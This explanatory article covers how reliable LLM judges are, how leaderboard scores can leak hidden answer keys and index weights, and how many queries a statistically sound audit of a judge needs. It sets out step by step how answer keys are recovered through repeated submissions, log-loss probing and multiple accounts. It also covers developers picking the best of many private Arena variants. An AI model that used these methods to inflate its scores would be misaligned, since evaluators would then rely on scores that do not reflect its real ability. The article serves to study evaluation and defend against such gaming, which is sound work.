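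Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the text of a rubric can partly predict a judge's verdict. They trained a classifier on about 43,000 criteria that clinicians wrote for HealthBench, a medical test. Without seeing a response, the classifier predicted better than chance whether the judge would say that the response met a criterion. This could simply mean that some criteria are harder to meet. For example, stating the correct dose of a drug is harder than being polite.

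The researchers also reversed the responses or the criteria and checked whether the verdict changed. When they replaced a response that met a criterion with one that violated it, the verdict changed as it should in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8 percent of cases for one model's responses and 32.2 percent for another's. Some of the reversed texts may have been faulty, since a small language model wrote them. The judge was also a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B.

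Stronger judges do much better. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had 18 models check single rubric items against long research reports and records of coding work. They averaged each model's accuracy on items that the work met and items that it didn't, so guessing would score 50. The best model scored 94.7 on the reports, compared with a human reference score of 94.5. Another model scored 89.4 on the coding records, where the human reference score was 90.5. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, scored 51.6 on the reports.

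Small error rates add up over a long rubric. If errors were independent, a judge that graded 94.7 percent of items correctly would get all ten items of a rubric right only 58 percent of the time. At 89.4 percent accuracy, it would do so 33 percent of the time. Even an outsider who applied the exact rubric perfectly would therefore disagree with the judge on some items.

The choice of judge model matters much less when the judge has an official answer to compare with. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had several models grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges only 0.2 percent. Removing the rubric's criteria and levels but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. For exams like this one, an outsider with the answer key could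 predict most grades without seeing the rest of the rubric.

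## Can benchmark scores give away the hidden answers and weights?

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions, and its owner hides the answer key but reports the accuracy of anything a developer submits. The developer answers "yes" to everything and scores 54 percent, then changes the first answer to "no" and resubmits. If the score rises to 55 percent, the correct answer is "no". If it falls to 53 percent, the correct answer is "yes". By repeating this for each question, the developer can recover the whole key in about 100 submissions without reading any of the questions.

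*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that at first raises accuracy faster than changing one answer at a time. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above half, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept sheet is only slightly better than guessing, but their errors tend to cancel. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) tried a version of this on 1,000 questions, and accuracy rose from 50 to 80 percent within 1,000 submissions. Changing one answer at a time would have found the whole key by then, but after 100 submissions it would reach only about 55 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the majority vote.

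The majority vote also works when scores are rounded somewhat. On 1,000 questions, it needs scores accurate to about 3 percentage points, while changing a single answer moves the score by only 0.1 points.

An attacker learns nothing about the test's subject from either attack. Blum and Hardt simulated a 12,000-item test in which the leaderboard scored only 4,000 items. The attack raised the score on those 4,000, but its answers to the other 8,000 were no better than chance.

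### Six answers per submission

Some competitions ask for probabilities instead of plain answers and grade them by log-loss:

$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $p_i$ is the probability the contestant assigned to the correct answer to question $i$. A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes receive the largest penalty.

This kind of score can reveal several answers at once. Suppose a test has two yes/no questions, and a contestant gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on the first and 0.6 on the second. There are four possible answer keys:

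| Correct answers | Probabilities given to them | Log-loss | Accuracy if the contestant had answered "yes" twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.367 | 100% |
| Yes, no | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.570 | 50% |
| No, yes | 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.060 | 50% |
| No, no | 0.2 and 0.4 | 1.263 | 0% |

If the reported log-loss is 1.060, the answers must be "no" and "yes". Accuracy would not distinguish the two middle rows. Log-loss wouldn't either if the contestant had used 0.8 for both questions, so the contestant has to choose the probabilities carefully.

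Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this method in a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants had to sort 512 medical images into three categories. For most of the attack, Whitehill probed six images at a time. Six images have 729 possible answer keys, and Whitehill submitted probabilities that would give each key a distinguishable score. For images not yet probed, Whitehill gave every category a probability of one third, which adds a known amount to the log-loss whatever the answer is. A program then compared the reported score with the score each of the 729 keys would produce and picked the key with the closest match.

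After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 answers and a log-loss of 0.00000. This put him fourth among 848 contestants, tied with several others. He had not trained a classifier or even downloaded the images.

The attack worked because Kaggle reported precise scores, accepted up to five submissions a day, and graded the same 512 images every time. At five a day, 98 submissions take 20 days. The attack didn't work on images that had never been scored, so Whitehill dropped to 225th in the final results, which Kaggle computed on a test set about four times as large.

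### How to stop the leak

Rounding the score is the simplest defence. Whitehill simulated a harder version of the attack, in which the contestant doesn't know which quarter of the test set the leaderboard uses. With scores to five decimal places, the attack recovered 93.6 percent of the answers. With three places it recovered 59.4 percent, and with one 38.8 percent, not far above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. But rounding also hides small improvements from honest contestants.

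Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism reports a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point and a previous best of 70, a submission that scores 70.4 still shows 70, and one that scores 72.3 shows 72 after rounding. Someone who changes one answer out of 1,000 will therefore usually see the same score whether the change was right or wrong.

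The researchers also proved how much this helps. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can inflate a score by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of test items. With the Ladder, the error stays below a limit proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

On a 1,000-question test, increasing the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 can make an ordinary leaderboard's error about ten times as large, but it raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about 14 percent. When Blum and Hardt recomputed the rankings for a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's system, so using it would have made little difference to honest contestants.

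But Zheng estimates that the guarantee requires roughly 1,000 questions for a leaderboard that reports scores in steps of 10 percentage points, and a million for steps of one point. By the same rule, a test with 120 questions could safely report scores only in steps of about 20 points, so most competing AI models would tie. The rule protects against the worst possible attacker, so it is stricter than most leaderboards need.

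Zheng also found ways around the Ladder. An attacker who opens a new account for every submission has no previous best, so each submission gets its own score. Showing only exact ranks instead of scores doesn't help either, because two accounts can submit answer sheets that differ in one answer, and their ranks reveal which answer is right.

The most reliable remedy is the one that caught Whitehill, a final test set that nobody receives scores on until the competition is over.

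Private benchmarking addresses contamination, a different leak in which a company trains on questions a tester has sent to its model. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for double-blind evaluations like the ones Google DeepMind describes. With secure hardware, a small Llama model took 0.0535 seconds per question, compared with 0.0530 without protection. A purely cryptographic version, which doesn't require trust in any hardware, took 12.3 seconds per question and exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes of data over 5,153 questions. Both versions report the scores, so a developer who could run the test repeatedly could still learn from them.

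### How much do private AI tests reveal?

The best-documented current example is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that require an AI system to infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. From 2020 to 2024, four competitions used the same 100 private tasks for both interim and final scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that participants received about 10,000 scores and warns that each could reveal a little about the hidden tasks.

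Each answer on this benchmark is a whole grid, so contestants can't simply flip it like a yes or no. But *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that they can infer what the hidden tasks are like by changing their programs and watching the score. If a team adds a routine for symmetrical patterns and solves one more task, at least one hidden task probably involves symmetry. This helps the team raise its score on this test without necessarily making its program better at reasoning.

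The organisers now use two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. During a competition, the leaderboard shows scores on the "semi-private" set, and the private set decides the winners at the end. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in that year's competition, about ten per team. If each task is simply right or wrong, a score can take only 121 values, so it conveys no more information than seven yes/no answers. Ten such scores contain far too little information to reconstruct 120 grids, although teams that submitted more often or shared their findings could learn more about the types of task.

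ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, also has to send the semi-private tasks to AI companies when it tests their models. It asks the companies to agree not to keep the data and releases a new version of the test about once a year. It compares scores on the semi-private tasks with scores on the public ones, which anyone can train on. If the gap narrows, the hidden tasks may have leaked. In the 2026 competition, ARC Prize runs entries without internet access, so a program can't send the tasks to its developer, and requires teams to publish their code before they receive official private scores.

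### Twenty-seven tries at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, because users write the prompts and vote on the answers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts those votes into scores. The hidden grading rule is whatever makes people vote for an answer, and a developer can still learn about it by entering many versions of a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted the 27 Meta versions mentioned earlier and 10 private models from Google by collecting battles from the site between January and March 2025. Even if all of a company's versions were equally good, the highest score would tend to be too high, because some versions get more favorable voters by chance.

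The researchers, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, tested this by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The benefit was larger in a simulation, but the April 2025 version of the paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

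LMArena, which runs the site, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. It also objected that the size of the simulated benefit depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning just under 52 percent of the time. The advantage shrinks as new users vote on the published model.

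This answers the claim about luck well. But the two larger Cohere models were different, and a developer who enters different versions can find out which one voters prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers' technical note, argues that helping developers choose the best model is part of a benchmark's job. Each version is also a query for someone trying to work out the grading rule. If the version with longer and more cheerful answers scores 38 points higher, the developer learns something about the voters, though not which of the two changes they liked.

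Meta entered a version of Llama 4 designed to please voters. In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), the organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison also criticised the organisers' first response to Singh and colleagues for ignoring the main point, that companies could choose the best of dozens of scores and leave the rest unpublished.

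The site, now called Arena, still allows this kind of testing. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test multiple unreleased versions, with no fixed limit. Each version normally receives at least 1,000 votes, and the developer privately receives the results and conversation data. Since September 2025, the site has marked the score of a model tested this way as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This reduces the effect of luck, but developers can still learn just as much from comparing versions.

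The conversations may be more useful than the scores. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions graded by an LLM judge. The model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent when the share of Arena data in the mixture rose from zero to 70 percent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard doesn't use human votes, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ.

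### What voters reward

The organisers have estimated part of the voters' grading rule themselves. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published under the organisation's earlier name, they added four features of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models after allowing for style. Each $z$ is a difference in style between the two answers, and each $\gamma$ measures how much that difference affects the vote. For length, $z$ starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

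Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). Between two equally strong models, a normalised length difference of one unit raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent. A one-unit difference in lists raises the chance for the answer with more lists to less than 51 percent.

Adjusting for style changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

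These figures come from votes on ordinary answers, not from paired edits, so confounding is a problem. When the researchers left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Length could itself reflect something the formula omits, such as a fuller explanation. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials as the next step.

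In an April 2025 update, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, but most of that advantage disappeared once the formula allowed for length, formatting and which model had written the answer. The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and the coefficient for emoji was close to zero.

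The estimates don't necessarily apply to other tasks. In August 2025 the organisers stopped adjusting the search leaderboard for style by default, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 they found that, in battles that began as ordinary chats, voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

### Answers, scoring instructions and weights

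There appears to be no published case of an outsider using scores to recover the hidden answers, scoring instructions or weights of a current AI benchmark. Whitehill recovered a complete answer key, but from a 2017 competition for image classifiers. The organisers of ARC-AGI describe leakage as a risk but don't report that anyone has reconstructed their tasks.

Scoring instructions are harder to recover than answers, because they apply to responses nobody has written yet. A developer could submit the same model twice to a safety benchmark with a private evaluator, once with an explanation added to every refusal. A higher total for that version would suggest that the evaluator rewards explanations, but it wouldn't show on which prompts or why. The Arena's style analysis is the closest real example. It measures some of what affects the votes, but the voters are people without a rubric, and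 the organisers had individual votes, not just total scores.

Weights are the easiest to recover when the owner publishes the separate results. Suppose an index is a weighted average of tests in maths, coding and safety, and two models have these scores:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Safety | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 68 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 50 | 67 |

Call the weights for maths and coding $m$ and $c$. All three weights add up to 1, so the weight for safety is $1 - m - c$. Putting model A's scores into the average gives $80m + 60c + 50(1-m-c) = 68$, and model B's scores give a similar equation. They simplify to

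$$30m + 10c = 18, \qquad 10m + 40c = 17$$

The only solution is $m = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, which leaves 0.2 for safety. If the owner had rounded the index to whole numbers, the weights for maths and coding could each be wrong by about 0.02. Fitting a regression to scores from more models would reduce this error. The same kind of regression recovered the points for each criterion in the teaching assistants' exam grades.

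The calculation fails if the index includes a test whose results the owner keeps private, or if the owner rescales the scores in an unknown way before averaging them. It also becomes unreliable if models that do well on one test do equally well on the others, because many different weights would then produce nearly the same index.

Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, so its index would be a good place to test the method. The method could also be tried on the Agent Arena Index, which Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* lists alongside six narrower indexes in November 2026. If the overall index is a weighted average of the six, the scores of six sufficiently different models would be enough to find the weights.

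## How many queries does a reliable audit need?

An outsider can recover the weights of an index from a few scores because the owner applies the same arithmetic to every model. An LLM judge is less regular. Suppose an auditor suspects that a judge prefers answers with headings. The auditor makes a paired edit by adding headings to an answer, and asks the judge to choose between the two versions. A single verdict is weak evidence, because a judge that had no preference about headings would still choose the version with headings about half the time. The auditor therefore needs many pairs, ideally each from a different prompt.

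An auditor might report a preference that doesn't exist, which is a false positive, or miss one that does. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive, known as the significance level. They usually aim for 80 percent statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if there is one.

### Smaller effects need many more pairs

The effect size here is the distance between 50 percent and the judge's true rate of choosing headings. The auditor needs this many pairs:

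$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

In this formula, $p_0$ is the rate without any preference (0.5), and $p_1$ is the true rate the auditor wants to be able to detect. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for 5 percent significance, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80 percent power. For a true rate of 60 percent,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\times 0.49}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

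If the true rate is 55 percent, the numerator hardly changes but the denominator halves, so the auditor needs about four times as many pairs, 783 in total.

With 194 pairs, a judge with no preference would choose headings 97 times on average, and a count of 111 or more would be statistically significant. A judge that truly favors headings 60 percent of the time would choose them about 116 times on average and reach 111 about 80 percent of the time.

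With only 50 pairs, the power would fall to about 30 percent, and headings would have to win at least 32 times (64 percent) for the result to be significant. Any significant result in favour of headings would therefore exaggerate a true preference of 60 percent.

The auditor may not care about small preferences. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) builds a tolerance for them into its formulas for auditing classifiers. If the auditor regards a 52 percent preference as harmless and wants to show that the judge exceeds it, $p_0$ becomes 0.52. Detecting a 60 percent preference then takes about 303 pairs instead of 194.

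Scores contain more information than choices. If the differences between the two versions' scores follow a bell curve, a 60 percent win rate corresponds to an average difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. An auditor who can see the scores needs only about 125 pairs to detect that difference.

An auditor who wants to measure the preference, not just detect it, can instead choose enough pairs for a narrow margin of error. About 385 pairs give a margin of 5 percentage points either way, and about 2,400 give a margin of 2 points. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) partly justifies its 500 pairs per condition this way. If a surrogate agrees with the judge on 80 percent of 500 fresh cases, the same calculation gives a margin of about 3.5 points.

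### Testing 100 attributes

An auditor who tests 100 attributes will probably get false positives even if the judge ignores all of them. At a 5 percent significance level, five tests would come out positive on average, and the chance of at least one false positive is over 99 percent if the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each attribute is tested at the 0.05 percent level. This raises $z_\alpha$ from 1.96 to 3.48.

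| Judge's true rate of choosing the edited version | Pairs needed to test one attribute | Pairs needed per attribute to test 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 114 |
| 60% | 194 | 464 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,865 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 11,700 |
| 51% | about 19,600 | about 46,700 |

The correction multiplies the number of pairs per attribute by only 2.4, but each attribute needs its own edits, so testing 100 attributes for a 55 percent preference would take 186,500 pairs.

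Even a rate of 51 percent can matter, because an average can hide larger effects, as it did in the audit of X. Suppose the judge chooses headings 60 percent of the time on one type of prompt that makes up a tenth of the sample, and has no preference on the rest. The overall rate is then 51 percent, which takes about 19,600 pairs to detect. If the auditor tested only that type of prompt, 194 pairs would be enough.

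Bonferroni can be too strict for an auditor who only wants a list of leads. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/100, and so on. If 20 of the 100 attributes affect the judge, the threshold is close to 1 percent, and detecting a 55 percent preference takes roughly 1,200 pairs per attribute. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compares AI systems with and without web search, applies this correction to its main tests and labels the rest exploratory.

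### Ten edits per prompt

The formula assumes the pairs are independent. If the auditor collects ten answers to each prompt and adds headings to all of them, the verdicts for each prompt will probably be similar. For example, the judge may favor headings in all ten travel guides written for one prompt and in none of the ten poems written for another.

Statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the number of pairs:

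$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt. With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The auditor then needs about 2,190 pairs instead of 783 to detect a 55 percent preference.

This can still be worthwhile, because those pairs come from 220 prompts instead of 783. But at a correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs at least 157 different prompts, however many answers each one has.

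Even a small correlation between verdicts on the same item can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each item has many verdicts. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) used 84,088 calls to 12 language models to test whether a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. Combining repeated calls left 8,387 scores from only 63 test items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within items was just 0.066, yet Temkit estimates that the scores carried only as much information as about 870 independent ones.

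The experiment also shows why auditors should start a new conversation for each query. A history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts shifted the judges' answers by about 5 percentage points on average, which is the difference between no preference (50 percent) and a 55 percent preference for headings.

### Repeated calls to the same judge

A judge may give different verdicts on the same pair because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Asking again reduces this randomness, but it doesn't show how the judge treats other prompts. If $n$ is the number of prompts and $k$ the number of calls per prompt, the variance of the average result is

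$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated calls on the same prompt. Increasing $k$ shrinks only the $\sigma_w^2$ term.

In Temkit's pilot tests, an average of 95.9 percent of repeated verdicts matched the majority verdict for that item. If the judge in the headings example were this consistent, the variance between calls would be at most about 0.04, out of a total of about 0.25. These are the standard errors, which measure the typical error in the estimated preference:

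| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, one call each | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 prompts, ten calls each | 2,000 | 3.3 points |
| 2,000 prompts, one call each | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

Whether repeats are enough depends on whether the auditor wants to draw conclusions beyond the prompts tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. An auditor who wants to know whether the judge prefers headings on 200 particular prompts can get a precise answer by repeating them. To draw conclusions about other prompts, the auditor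 needs a larger sample of prompts.

Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate how much results vary between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, gives an example from two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged about 83 percent. The models' results varied more from question to question on word problems about tables, while inconsistent answers to the same question were more common on problems about logical validity. Repeating each question would therefore be more useful for the logic problems.

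A majority vote among repeated verdicts doesn't help much if the judge keeps making the same mistake. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five.

There is no standard number of runs per prompt. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed audits of chatbots' brand recommendations and found that researchers ran each prompt 5 to 40 times, choosing the number by budget or intuition. In a simulated comparison of two versions of a single prompt, five runs of each gave only 15 to 19 percent power to detect a large difference, and reaching 80 percent took 15 to 25 runs. But in a real dataset with 250 questions, one or two runs per question were enough to distinguish the questions reliably.

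Żatuchin suggests running a small pilot and then using this rule:

$$\text{runs per prompt} = 4 \times \frac{\text{variance between runs}}{\text{variance between prompts}}$$

With this many runs, 80 percent of the variation in the prompts' average results reflects real differences between prompts. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them because they came from synthetic data. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.

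### When one attribute changes the effect of another

Headings might raise the judge's scores for long answers and lower them for short ones. The auditor can test for this interaction with a factorial design, which includes every combination of the two attributes. Here that means short and long answers, each with and without headings.

*Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) works through an example from an earlier experiment, in which Libgober emailed 96 Californian lawyers, posing as people seeking help with a drink-driving charge. The emails signalled the sender's race, gender and income, and Libgober randomly assigned 12 lawyers to each of the eight combinations. The outcome was whether the lawyer replied.

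| Signalled income | Replies to men | Replies to women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37.5% | 16.7% | 20.8 points |
| Low | 29.2% | 29.2% | 0 points |

The main effect of gender is the average of the two differences, 10.4 points. The interaction between gender and income is half the gap between those differences, also 10.4 points. Neither was statistically significant. The effect of race was larger, at 18.75 points in favour of senders with names typical of white people, and was barely significant.

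The researchers used every email to estimate all of these effects, so they didn't need a separate experiment for each attribute. But 96 emails were too few. Pashley and colleagues calculate that a repeat of the same size would have a 53 percent chance of detecting a race effect of 18.75 points, and a 21 percent chance of detecting an effect of 10.4 points.

They then calculate that a new study would need 768 lawyers to detect all three effects at once: race, gender, and the interaction between gender and income. With that many, the study would almost certainly detect the race effect and would have an 89 percent chance of detecting each of the other two, so its chance of detecting all three would be about 80 percent (0.89 × 0.89). A Bonferroni correction for all seven main effects and interactions in the design raises the number of lawyers to 1,152.

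Interactions take more queries to detect than overall preferences because the auditor has to compare two effects, each measured on only part of the sample. Detecting an overall 55 percent preference for headings takes 783 pairs. Detecting that the preference is 5 points stronger in long answers than in short ones takes about 3,100 pairs, half of them long and half short. A list of 100 attributes also has 4,950 possible two-way interactions, so an auditor will usually have to choose a few to test.

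### When the auditor has to guess

So far, the auditor has known which answers have headings. Advertising auditors often don't know the race or gender of the people who saw an ad, so they guess. One common method estimates race from surnames and addresses.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, tested this method on 100,000 voters in North Carolina. About 47 percent of the people it labelled as Black were white, and about 14 percent of those it labelled as white were Black. The researchers then worked out how such errors would affect an audit that compares paired job ads.

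Suppose a platform shows an ad to 8 percent of Black users and 12 percent of white users in an audience with equal numbers of both. Its viewers are 40 percent Black, 10 points below the 50 percent expected without skew. Now suppose half the people labelled as Black are white, and one in seven of those labelled as white is Black. The ad reaches 10 percent of the group labelled as Black and 11.4 percent of the group labelled as white. The auditor would calculate that 46.7 percent of viewers were Black, a skew of 3.3 points instead of 10. Detecting this smaller skew would take about nine times as many viewers.

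Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these errors always shrink a real skew and never create a false one. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, about 650 of whom saw each ad, an uncorrected audit missed some substantial skews. The larger ones included cases in which the platform delivered an ad to Black users at about 74 percent of the normal rate and to white users at about 126 percent.

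The researchers corrected the counts using the method's known error rates, and the corrected audit detected these skews. They tested the correction only in simulations. It ignores uncertainty about the error rates and assumes that the platform's algorithm responds to people's true race.

An auditor of an LLM judge faces a similar problem when edits fail. If the rewriter fails to make the reply more polite in a fifth of the pairs, a true 55 percent preference for politeness will look like 54 percent, and the auditor will need about 1,220 pairs instead of 783.

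Some auditors use a second language model to label attributes such as politeness. If its errors are related to something else that affects the grade, they can create false effects as well as hide real ones. In a similar case, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a judge's scores to compare four conditions that were really the same. The uncorrected scores falsely showed a difference every time, but it disappeared after a correction based on 30 human ratings per condition.

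### Searching on one set, testing on another

Automated searches, such as those for unexpected reward-model biases, test many attributes and keep the most promising. This selection makes the attributes' effects look larger than they are, just as picking the best of many model versions on Chatbot Arena inflates its score. Suppose an auditor tests 100 attributes on 200 pairs each, and none of them affects the judge's choices. By chance alone, responses with the most successful attribute will win about 59 percent of the time. On new pairs, they would win about 50 percent.

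The auditor should therefore search on one set of prompts and test the resulting attributes on another. The correction for multiple testing then has to cover only the attributes tested on the second set. With five attributes, each has to be significant at the 1 percent level, and detecting a 55 percent preference takes about 1,165 pairs per attribute instead of 1,865.

In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) audit models for signs that they have trained on test questions. They split the data into three sets, one to develop the detection method, one to estimate its power and one to run the audit. They keep all outputs for the same question in one set so that information doesn't leak between sets. Choosing each query based on earlier answers can make an audit more efficient, but they prove that a given number of new questions can still reveal only a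 limited amount.

Shihab and colleagues also found that a simple sample-size formula, similar to the one for headings, was unreliable when it recommended small samples. It missed its target in all nine cases they checked. Simulating the exact test beforehand gave safer sample sizes, though they tended to be larger than necessary.

### Stopping early

If headings win 45 of the first 50 pairs, there is little reason to send another 733. But an auditor can't simply check the result repeatedly and stop as soon as it becomes significant. Checking ten times at equal intervals raises the risk of a false positive from 5 percent to about 19 percent.

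*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) increases the sample five essays at a time until the margin of error for a grader's bias excludes zero. The result usefully describes how quickly a bias shows up, but the procedure would produce too many false positives as a test for bias.

A sequential test lets the auditor check after every pair without increasing that risk. In one version, which Chugg and colleagues developed for fairness audits, the auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets a fifth of the current total on headings before each verdict. A win multiplies the total by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the judge has no preference, the bets are fair, and the probability that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop at $20 and report a preference for headings with a false-positive risk of at most 5 percent.

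If the judge's true preference is 60 percent, the sequential test takes about 150 pairs on average. A fixed test that looks only for a preference in favour of headings would need 153. The sequential test saves queries when the preference is stronger than expected. At 70 percent, it stops after about 50 pairs on average. At 55 percent, betting a fifth each time makes no progress on average, so the auditor would have to bet less.

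### How many studies calculate their power?

Studies of judges and reward models don't seem to report power calculations as standard practice, though nobody appears to have counted how many do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which tests whether judges favour medical answers from their own model. They calculated that 114 observations would give 90 percent power to detect a win rate of 65 percent, and used 620 questions in one experiment and 200 patient scenarios in another. In the first, judges ranked their own model's answers 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges did.

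Temkit's sample-size justification allows for clustering. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a comparison of AI graders for counselling sessions, estimates power by simulation but also reports "observed power", calculated from the effects in its own data. Observed power adds little to a p-value, because a result exactly at the 5 percent threshold always has an observed power of about 50 percent.

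The formula can also be applied to existing studies of reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs per attribute, which gives only about a 50 percent chance of detecting a true preference of 60 percent in any one evaluator, though it is plenty for a preference as strong as the one for lists. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used 240 pairs per comparison, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference of about 59 percent.

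### Money and time

Suppose each query contains 2,000 tokens, including the instructions and both answers, and the judge replies with 300 tokens. The auditor sends each pair of answers in both orders to control for any preference for the first or second position, so each pair takes two queries.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, and OpenAI's price table adds $50 per million output tokens. The same table lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud-computing company, the smaller GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives prices of $8 and $40. At these rates, the audits would cost:

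| Audit | Queries | Luna | Sol | Fable 5.2 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute, 60% preference | 388 | $0.14 | $3 | $11 | $14 |
| One attribute, 55% preference | 1,566 | $0.55 | $11 | $44 | $55 |
| The same, with ten answers per prompt | about 4,390 | $1.54 | $31 | $123 | $154 |
| 100 attributes, 55% preference | 373,000 | $131 | $2,611 | $10,444 | $13,055 |

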